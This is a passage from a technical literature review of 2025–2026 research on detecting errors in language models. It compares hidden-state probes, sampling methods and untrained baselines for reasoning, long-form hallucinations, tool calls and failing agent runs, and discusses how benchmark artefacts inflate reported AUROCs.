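The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both, detectors lost little performance when moved from easy problems to hard ones, and more when moved from hard to easy. The results differ mainly in the size of the loss on GSM8K, probably in part because the studies used different metrics.

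Davidov and colleagues report *selective accuracy*, the share of correct answers among those the system didn't stop. On GSM8K, this can only vary between about 88%, for random abstention, and 100%, so a detector that is much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones would look only slightly worse on their graph. Suppose that 12% of answers are wrong, the system abstains on half of all answers, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 then gives a selective accuracy of about 97%, and one with an AUROC of 0.70 gives about 94%.

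The metric doesn't explain the good transfer to OlympiadBench, because selective accuracy has much more room to vary there. The training data may matter more. Davidov and colleagues transferred the probe, which they had trained on the model's own solutions and their outcomes. The trajectory study kept the base probe fixed and transferred only the classifier of curve shapes. A typical curve for a short grade-school solution may look different from one for a competition problem, even if the hidden states indicate errors in the same way. Nobody has run both methods on the same models with the same metric, which would settle how much each difference matters.

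### Twenty-five reasoning tasks

The largest transfer matrix for reasoning is in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). It covers GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, date calculations and questions about sarcasm. However, the paper's probes don't predict whether the model's answer is wrong.

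They had the model solve each question step by step and saved its hidden states. Then they asked the same question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced one hidden state in this second run with a saved one. They labelled the saved state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A chain that ends in a wrong answer can still contain recovering states. For one arithmetic question whose answer is 48, the written chain ended in 80, yet the model answered 48 when given some of the hidden states from that chain.

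The probes distinguished recovering states from failed ones with an average in-domain AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When trained on one task and tested on another, they scored above chance (0.5) for 587 of the 600 task pairs. For Llama, transfer AUROC averaged 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, so the probes kept roughly 62% and 44% of their in-domain advantage over chance. The corresponding AUROCs for Qwen were 0.67 and 0.62.

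Probes transferred poorly to and from arithmetic. In Llama, probes trained on arithmetic scored 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of reasoning, and probes trained on other types scored 0.55 to 0.63 on arithmetic. Transfer among the remaining types ranged from 0.62 to 0.75. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic needs more steps of computation, so its recovering states may have less in common with those of other types.

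Many tasks therefore seem to share some signal related to having the answer available. This signal might simply reflect how far the solution has got, because states near the end of a chain are more likely to contain the finished answer. A probe could then score above chance on a new task by recognising progress. That would not help detect errors, because wrong solutions also reach their end.

### Finding where a solution fails

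An operator who wants to correct a solution needs to know where it failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden-state probes can locate the failure, using 144,000 solutions from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. They cut off the incorrect solutions at many points and had the model finish several times from each point.

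Based on these repeated attempts, the failures fall into three groups. In a *capability gap*, the model almost never reaches the right answer, even from the start. In a *near miss*, it can still succeed from every point tested. The remaining solutions are recoverable at first but become unrecoverable partway through, for example after a sign error. A solution counts as unrecoverable once the success rate stays at or below 10% at every later point tested. This point differs from the earliest wrong step, which ProcessBench marks, because the model may later correct that step.

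Before testing the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 above that of the best comparison method that doesn't use hidden states, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Task | Model | Lead over best comparison | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the final answer is right | 4B | 0.036 | No |
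| Predict whether the final answer is right | 8B | 0.037 | No |
| Separate capability gaps from failures partway | 4B | 0.049 | No |
| Separate capability gaps from failures partway | 8B | 0.055 | Yes |

The probe for final answers scored 0.81 in both models, but a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks, did nearly as well, scoring 0.78 and 0.77. Many studies compare probes only with token probabilities or stated confidence, and their probes' advantage would probably also shrink if they were compared with a classifier like this one.

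The one detector that passed used transcoder features and works only after a solution has failed. Its results for the two models are almost the same, and both confidence intervals include 0.05, so the pass at 8B is uncertain.

No single probe found the point of failure better than a rule that uses only the solution's length. Solutions typically become unrecoverable about 70% to 75% of the way through, so the rule guesses a late step. In the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the point of failure 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained for this purpose. The probe scored lower than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting but not clearly under another. In the 8B model, the only probe tested estimates the chance of success at each point, and it scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3%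 for the rule.

These results don't prove that the information is missing from the hidden states. The labels depend on only 4 to 16 attempts at each point tested, and some of the saved hidden states came from an earlier position than intended. Subhnil and colleagues think noise in the labels is the more important limitation.

The probe for final answers was also worst at catching errors that the model couldn't recover from by continuing. In the 8B model, with a threshold of 0.5, it classified 81% of the solutions with such errors, which failed partway, as correct, compared with 47% of near misses. Another probe on the same hidden states, trained mainly on the success rates from the repeated attempts, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The two probes differ in several other ways, so the training labels may not be the only cause.

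### Detectors that need no training

Comparing several answers to the same question needs no training, but it works less well when the answers contain reasoning.

One solution to the cookie problem might calculate 4 × 24 = 96 and then 96 / 16 = 6. Another might calculate that each person gets 24 / 16 = 1.5 cookies per batch, so four batches give 6. Both are correct, but they share little wording. A method that compares the full texts can wrongly treat this variety as uncertainty, as happened with programs on HumanEval.

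Comparing only the final answers solves the problem here. But a proof has no short final answer to compare, and several different trip plans can all be correct. Comparing answers also can't detect an error the model makes every time.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, developed detectors that need only one answer. One of them, fDBD, measures how close the model was to choosing a different token. For each alternative token, it computes

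distance = (logit of top token − logit of alternative) / ‖w_top − w_alternative‖

where w is the vector of weights that turns the last hidden state into a token's logit. For example, if the logits are 12 and 10 and the weight vectors are 4 apart, the distance is 0.5. The method scales these distances by the size of the hidden state, measured from an estimated centre, and averages them over the alternatives and over all tokens in the solution. A small average suggests an error.

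Liu and colleagues compared it with perplexity and with three methods that sample several answers. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Lexical similarity (several answers) | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| SelfCheckGPT (several answers) | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
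| Semantic entropy (several answers) | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| fDBD (one answer) | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

On GSM8K, fDBD leads SelfCheckGPT by only about 0.01, and the sampling methods used three samples in this comparison. The stronger argument for fDBD is that it adds about 2% to the time per token and doesn't require generating extra answers.

The advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. Someone who compared detectors on trivia alone could therefore reject one that works better on reasoning.

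## Detecting errors in long-form text

A biography or a page of medical advice has no final answer to grade, and it usually mixes true claims with false ones. Suppose a model writes biographies of 30 claims each, and every claim has a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the biographies contain no error. A detector that gives one label per response would have to flag nearly four in five of them, and a reader would still have to check all 30 claims in each flagged biography. Labels for whole responses are also poor training data for a probe, because most of the hidden states in a "wrong" biography come from true claims.

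### Labelling claims, entities and spans

In the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911," the birthplace and birth year are correct, but her 1911 prize was for chemistry.

Claim-level labelling splits a text into short claims and checks each one. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes how researchers did this for biographies of 183 subjects. A language model split the text into "atomic facts", then people corrected the split and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The Curie sentence would give separate claims about her birthplace, her birth year and her prize, and only the last would be false. But splitting rewords the text, so it can be unclear which of the original tokens a probe should read.

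Entity-level labelling marks names, dates, numbers and citations in the original text, so a detector can score each one as the model writes it. This works well for an invented person or citation, but less well for the Curie sentence, where every entity is real and either "Physics" or "1911" could count as the mistake.

Span-level labelling marks the words that are wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues note that RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses from six models, has word-level labels of this kind.

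Automatic labels can be badly wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a language model compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles and labelled 20 of them as contradicted. A manual check overturned 15 of those labels.

### False claims and unsupported claims

The RAGTruth labels mark text that a supplied document doesn't support. In one example, a data record for a restaurant in Santa Barbara lists its WiFi as "no", but Llama 2 7B's description mentions free WiFi. If the restaurant has since added free WiFi, that claim is now true, but the record still doesn't support it. A faithful summary of an inaccurate news story, on the other hand, can contain false claims that the story supports.

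A detector trained on trivia questions should have a better chance of catching errors in biographies than in summaries. For trivia answers and for biographies written without a source document, a detector has to rely on what the model learned in training. When the model summarizes a document, the evidence is in the prompt, so a detector can look for signs that the model ignored it.

Even for claims about the world, the label depends on which source the checker uses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked biographical claims against both the web and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. A detector trained on labels from one source and tested on labels from the other could appear to fail only because the labels had changed.

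### Detecting invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on entity labels. They gave models thousands of prompts that call for detailed answers, on subjects such as medicine, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each response, searched the web, and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

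The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can get the same label as an invented one. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 entities. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling method caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Their probe applies logistic regression to every token i, which gives the probability p_i that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest p_i among its tokens, because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the final "02". The training loss combines a term for tokens with a term for whole entities:

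loss = (1 − ω) · Σ_tokens a_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_entities BCE(y, max p_i)

The label y is 1 for hallucinated text and 0 otherwise, and BCE is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight a_i is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs to give only one token in each hallucinated entity a high score.

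A second version of the detector also trains LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's layers. Training these adapters can change what the model writes. When training didn't penalize such changes, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the adapted Llama 3.1 8B to the original in only 35.9% of comparisons. Adding a penalty on changes to the output probabilities raised this to 52.8% and lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.890.

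In the AUROC table below, LongFact is a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the researchers kept out of training.

| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
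| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.714 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The trained detectors have their clearest lead on long text. Semantic entropy also takes a lot of compute on long text, because the model has to write ten new continuations for each entity, starting just before it. The TriviaQA scores are probably higher than they would be in normal use, since the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none.

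The LoRA detector for the 70B model catches 72% of the hallucinated entities on LongFact when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. On a page with 40 correct entities and 10 hallucinated ones, it would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag 4 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

Asking a model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination works much worse on long responses than on trivia answers. For the two Llama models, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia answers but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long responses.

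Token probabilities may work for entities but not for whole claims. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that output probability and entropy separated correct from incorrect claims in long responses no better than guessing. A claim includes many words the model could have replaced without changing the meaning, while most tokens in an entity carry the fact. This might explain why perplexity reached 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact entities.

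### Training on trivia and testing on long text

Trivia labels are much cheaper than labels for long text, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether trivia labels could replace them. They trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either trivia or long text, then tested each probe on both. On long text, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than the probes trained on long text, however many trivia examples they had. On trivia, the probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 below the trivia-trained probes.

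If the long-form probe scores about 0.85, as in the table, the trivia-trained probe scores about 0.75 and its recovered share is about 71%. This is better transfer than most results show for mathematics or code. But perplexity, which needs no training, scores 0.76 on the same test set, so the trivia-trained probe may have no practical use there.

The test was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because with both kinds of training data the probe learns to judge a name, date or similar item at the tokens where it appears. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks, from seven short-answer benchmarks to individual claims in biographies and other texts. They found a modest signal that was close to chance in some domains.

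The detectors behind the MATH results in the table were trained on both long text and trivia, but not on mathematics. Their results look far better than those of the trivia directions on GSM8K, but these detectors had access to the whole solution. Each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A long solution has more chances to contain a high score, and models probably write longer solutions to harder problems, so length could account for part of the results of 0.845 to 0.885. Length can't easily explain why the detectors beat perplexity, which the researchers computed in the same way. For the 8B model, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy, which compared the final answers of ten sampled solutions.

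### A less favourable test of the same detectors

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, took the detector that Obeso and colleagues released for Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on news summaries and answers to biomedical questions. They report the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves as one discards the answers with the highest error scores. Random ranking gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector averaged 0.38 on three short-answer datasets and −0.02 on three datasets with longer answers.

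This was a hard test for a detector of invented entities. The researchers treated each answer as a single entity, although the longer answers averaged 37.5 words. Two of the three datasets contain summaries, where an error may contradict the source without inventing an entity. The detector's failure is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on biographies.

Their own probes give a cleaner comparison between short and long answers. When they trained a SAPLMA probe in-domain on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.63 on short answers and 0.32 on longer ones. When they trained it on nine other datasets instead, it scored 0.46 and 0.03. The probe therefore recovered 73% of its in-domain score on short answers but only 9% on longer ones, so errors in longer answers were harder to detect and the probe transferred to them less well.

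Transfer looks better or worse depending on which model grades the answers. These figures use AlignScore, a small model that scores how well an answer agrees with a reference. With a language model as the grader, the recovered share for longer answers rose to 42%. On the biomedical questions, a probe trained on the language model's grades scored −0.08 against AlignScore's, even though it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The two graders apparently disagree so much about longer answers that a probe trained to predict one's grades can't predict the other's.

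### When a detector learns the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, by Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, examined why some detectors had done well on RAGTruth. The dataset has three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a JSON data record. Annotators found errors far more often in the business descriptions than in the other two tasks.

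The leading detector, ReDeEP, looks for responses in which the model pays little attention to the supplied text and its feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot. For Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.732 over the whole dataset but much lower within each task:

| Task | Responses with errors | ReDeEP | Logistic regression probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
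| News summaries | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | – | 0.732 | 0.795 |

As a control, Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP, without using any information about whether a response was wrong.

A smaller version of the calculation shows how this happens. Take 100 business descriptions and 100 news summaries with the error rates above:

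| Text | Wrong | Right | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86 | 14 | 1 |
| News summaries | 46 | 54 | 0 |

The 132 wrong texts and 68 right ones make 8,976 pairs. The detector ranks 86 × 54 = 4,644 pairs correctly and 46 × 14 = 644 incorrectly, and ties the other 3,688. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is (4,644 + 1,844) / 8,976 = 0.72. In an application that only writes summaries, the detector would give every text a score of 0, so its AUROC would be 0.50.

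A probe could easily learn this rule. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one to recognise the JSON task from Llama 2 7B's hidden states, and it made no mistakes. This doesn't prove a given detector relies on recognising the task, but ReDeEP's low scores within each task suggest that most of its overall score came from differences between tasks.

For Llama 2 7B, simple probes did at least as well as ReDeEP on all three tasks, though the reported scores are from the probes' best layer, which favours the probes. For Llama 3 8B, the probe scored 0.875 on question answering, compared with 0.597 for ReDeEP, but did slightly worse than ReDeEP on the other two tasks.

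The same problem can arise when a dataset pools several models. In RAGTruth, 65% of Mistral 7B's summaries contain errors, compared with 8% of GPT-4's. A detector that only recognised which model wrote each summary would score 0.81 on an equal number from each. Biographies carry a similar risk, because models make more mistakes about obscure people. In *SpanUQ* (2026), the hallucination rate was about three times as high for the least-known subjects as for the best-known. A detector could do well across such biographies by recognising obscure subjects, without being able to find the false claims within any one biography.

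The way researchers construct wrong answers can also make them easy to detect. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that on HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, a measure of word similarity between the hallucinated and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model's hidden states. On RAGTruth, none of the 22 detection methods in the paper did significantly better than chance.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The logistic regression probe scored 0.514, compared with 0.686 for one trained on SQuAD. A probe trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.448. Even within RAGTruth, probes for Llama 2 7B scored only 0.45 to 0.56 when trained on one of its three tasks and tested on another.

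The threshold may explain part of this failure. The AUROCs for logistic regression closely match its average recall, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no verdicts. If so, an AUROC near 0.5 may reflect a badly placed threshold, as with the trivia directions on GSM8K. But SAPLMA also ranked answers poorly. After training on RAGTruth, it flagged every SQuAD answer as a hallucination, and its AUROC was only 0.552.

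## Detecting wrong tool calls and failing agent runs

A detector for tool calls is most useful if it scores a call before the call runs. Unlike a false claim in a biography, which a reader can correct, a wrong tool call may already have cancelled a booking by the time anyone looks at it.

### How a tool call goes wrong

Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description that lists its parameters, their types and which ones are required. Ordinary software can check a call against the schema before running it, which catches some errors without a detector. The table shows how a call to `calculate_triangle_area` could go wrong when the user gives a base of 10 and a height of 5. The last column shows how often Yeats and colleagues found each kind of error in 750 calls by Qwen3-8B.

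| Error | Example | Does a schema check catch it? | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | a missing closing bracket | Yes | 0.1% |
| Invented tool or parameter | `width=10` instead of `base=10` | Yes | 0.4% |
| Missing argument | no height | Yes, if it is required | 0.1% |
| Wrong type | `height="five"` | Yes | 4.1% |
| Wrong value of the right type | `height=50` | Usually not | 5.5% |
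| Unneeded call | the user only asked what a triangle is | No | 0.9% |

A schema check would catch about 36 of Qwen3-8B's 84 wrong calls. On Glaive, a larger collection of Python tool calls, it would catch only about one in six of the model's errors, because most are wrong values.

A call can also match the schema and the user's request but be wrong given the state of the environment. For example, an agent might try to book a seat that another customer has taken since the agent checked. Yeats and colleagues test single calls with no changing environment, so their test items contain no errors of this kind.

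### Probes on single calls

Yeats and colleagues tested 18 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard items each. They dropped models that got about 80% or less of the calls right. For the rest, they trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state at the last token of the call, after the model has written all the arguments but before the call runs.

These probes mostly had AUROCs above 0.80, in line with SAPLMA's on tool calls in OpenHalDet. Probes for the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those for models of about 8 billion. The AUROC of perplexity, an untrained baseline, rose more with model size, from 0.62 to 0.80, so the probes' lead over it was much smaller in the large models. The test sets were small. Qwen3-8B's had 225 calls, about 25 of them wrong.

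The false-alarm rates are less encouraging. With the threshold set to catch 90% of wrong calls, probes on the later layers also flagged about 34% of correct calls in the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% in the smaller ones. If a 70-billion-parameter model makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong, such a probe would catch 90 of the wrong calls but also flag about 306 correct ones.

Some of the AUROC may come from recognising the programming language. Java and JavaScript items make up a fifth of the test but account for 59 of Qwen3-8B's 84 wrong calls, and for only 91 of its 666 correct ones. For a detector that only says yes or no,

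AUROC = (1 + share of wrong calls flagged − share of correct calls flagged) / 2

A detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call and nothing else would therefore score (1 + 0.70 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.78, or 0.77 for Llama 3.3 70B. RAGTruth has the same problem, since flagging every business description gave a respectable score there. Computing AUROC within each language would show how much the probes depend on the programming language.

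Probe scores also depend on the mix of errors a model makes. Probes scored 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B, which Yeats and colleagues left out of the main analysis, but only 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes 3, a model fine-tuned for tool use from the same base. Yeats and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for tool use may make errors harder to detect. However, 79% of Llama's wrong calls were type errors, compared with 31% of Hermes's, and a schema check would catch type errors without a probe.

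### Transfer between error types

Nobody can list every error before deployment, so Yeats and colleagues tested their probes on kinds of error absent from the training data. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and invalid syntax and tested them on unneeded calls, invented names and wrong types, then did the reverse. For many models, the probes scored above 0.75 in both directions. Probes for large models scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than probes for small ones. Perplexity scored just over 0.60 on the small models.

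They conclude that the probes learn features of incorrect tool calls in general, but the probes could instead be detecting the programming language. If both groups of errors are common in Java, a probe that learned to flag Java from one group would also do well on the other.

Probes for five models of about 8 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on Glaive, even on wrong values alone. All of Glaive's calls are in Python, so differences in programming language can't fully explain the probes' success. But when the researchers trained probes on wrong values in one dataset and tested them on wrong values in the other, AUROC peaked at only 0.70 to 0.75. Probes trained on the Leaderboard and tested on Glaive thus recovered roughly half of the in-domain signal, although the task and type of error were the same.

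### A comparison with resampling

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, also used Glaive data to test detectors on three models. Their detector is a small neural network that reads the last layer at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. They report accuracies of 72.7% to 86.4%, which need to be compared with the accuracy of accepting every call. They also tried resampling each call three times and checking for agreement.

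| Model | Accuracy of accepting every call | Detector accuracy | Wrong calls the detector caught | Wrong calls resampling caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 86% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 45% |

For Qwen, the detector caught 62% of the wrong calls but was less accurate overall than accepting every call. In the other two models, resampling caught more wrong calls than the detector and raised almost no false alarms. Healy and colleagues report higher recall for their detector than for resampling, but the detector's figure is an average over correct and wrong calls.

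The comparison is flawed because the two methods may not have been tested on the same calls. The resampling results for Llama imply that 24% of calls were wrong, while 43% were wrong in the detector's test. Using the last layer may also have hurt the detector's performance, since the probes of Yeats and colleagues worked best in the middle to late layers.

### Has anyone tested a trivia detector on tool calls?

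All of these detectors were trained on tool calls. Yeats and colleagues tested for a different type of error than they trained on, but the training and test calls had the same format and came from the same benchmark. Their experiment therefore measures transfer within tool calling, not transfer from trivia.

No published study appears to have trained a detector on trivia and tested it on tool calls. Recent work still tests trivia-trained probes on other factual questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), the best probe for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities.

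In the triangle example, as in a word problem, the user supplies all the facts, so a detector that has learned to spot gaps in knowledge may not help. A call that needs an airport code is closer to trivia if the model has to recall the code. A good transfer test would score arguments based on facts in the user's request separately from arguments the model has to recall.

The closest available experiment trains a detector on one kind of agent run and tests it on another. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduced the token probabilities of a whole run to 48 features, such as how confidence changes from step to step, and trained logistic regression on them. After training on agents that answered knowledge questions, the detector scored 0.620 on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. Detectors trained on GAIA scored 0.620 to 0.686. The transferred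 detector therefore did almost as well, but it was only 0.013 better than the token probability of the last step, which needs no training. The training runs also came from an agent with tools, so this transfer is easier than one from plain trivia answers.

### Which step went wrong?

An agent run can last dozens of steps, and an error may have no visible effect until much later. An agent that misreads a return date in step 3 might not book the flight until step 12. If it corrects the date in step 5, the mistake does no harm. Training labels for a detector need to cover both cases.

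The easiest way to label a run is to check whether the whole run succeeded. Researchers often copy this label to every step, so the sound early steps of a failed run count as failing. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the first serious error in each failed run that the agent never corrected. In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and it was still stuck when it reached the 30-step limit. The steps before step 8 count as on track. On 150 runs that humans also labeled, Gemini's label was within one step of the human label 80% of the time.

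With a threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on run labels would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs. Training on step labels reduced this to about 28%. Part of the improvement probably comes from step labels marking fewer moments as failing, which lowers scores in general. Comparing the two kinds of monitor at the same rate of caught failures would show whether step labels also make monitors better at telling failing runs from successful ones.

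Many failed runs contain no single step that makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. They replayed each failed run and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. They found such a change in 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the job.

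For runs without a decisive step, the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up as the failure. This is usually the end of the run, so a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in three sets of Llama runs. It beat GPT-4o and the researchers' own method. On failures with a verified decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. A high score for locating failures can therefore come entirely from how the benchmark labels runs.

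Naagarajan and Streif had more success in detecting whether a finished run had failed. Their detector needs no examples of failure. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each hidden-state coordinate over successful runs, then measures how unusual a new state h is:

distance = √( (1/d) · Σ ((h − μ) / σ)² )

Here d is the number of coordinates, and a run's score is the largest distance at any step. This score had an AUROC of 0.787 on 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.716 for counting steps. Removing the effect of transcript length lowered the AUROC to 0.679. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, the AUROC was 0.624.

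Even 0.787 leaves many false alarms when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail and the threshold flags 10% of the successful ones, only a quarter of the flagged runs are failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

### Predicting failure before the run ends

Stopping an agent run early when it is going to fail would save the resources needed to finish it. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether early signals predict failure well enough to do this.

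Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed from the Start* that strong signals of failure appear almost immediately in agent runs. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each action in TextCraft, where an agent makes items from recipes, and WebShop, where it shops online. For Qwen 2.5 7B in TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. Using these probes to stop runs saved 60% of the generated tokens at a setting meant to let 90% of successful runs finish. The 90% target applies to the whole run because false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks every round.

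In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found almost no early signal of failure when they compared attempts at the same task. They used runs by two open models, with ten attempts at each of 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench. Probes on hidden states from the first ten turns had an average AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. In a different collection of coding runs, a predictor given only each task's failure rate scored 0.945 over all runs but exactly 0.5 within each task.

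These findings are compatible. Ruan and colleagues calculated their AUROCs by comparing runs of different tasks, so their probes may mainly detect task difficulty, as many of the code probes did. The two studies also used different environments and models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to task difficulty.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate using a predictor to choose which tasks to attempt and to stop runs early. With a budget of two million tokens, a policy completed 162 tasks when it favoured those that another model had often solved, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. Adding early stopping to such a policy would have helped only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

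Within-task prediction improves as a run goes on. Among Llama 3 runs that lasted at least ten turns, AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Prediction tends to be worse for stronger agents. In a comparison of 17 models, AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Results from small or old models may therefore overstate how well a monitor would work on the best current agents.

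Changes of plan help explain why early signals are weak. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models on web research and difficult expert questions. In one task, the agent must identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, then tries Nobel laureates, and finds the right person only when it combines the clues. Its confidence at the second step is about a search it soon abandons. On BrowseComp, the web-research benchmark this task comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run.

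Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability score had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end of the run, the agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. The halfway scores may overstate how well a monitor would work during a live run, because the midpoint can't be identified until the run ends. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' experiments, checking one monitor at 25% of a run's final length gave 0.630, while checking it after a similar but fixed number of turns gave 0.566. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening during the run.

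### Moving a monitor to new websites, domains and agents

Few studies test a run monitor outside the setting it was trained in. Ruan and colleagues added a third environment, the household simulator ALFWorld, where their early probe for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.815. But they recalibrated the system there and say that transfer without recalibration remains untested.

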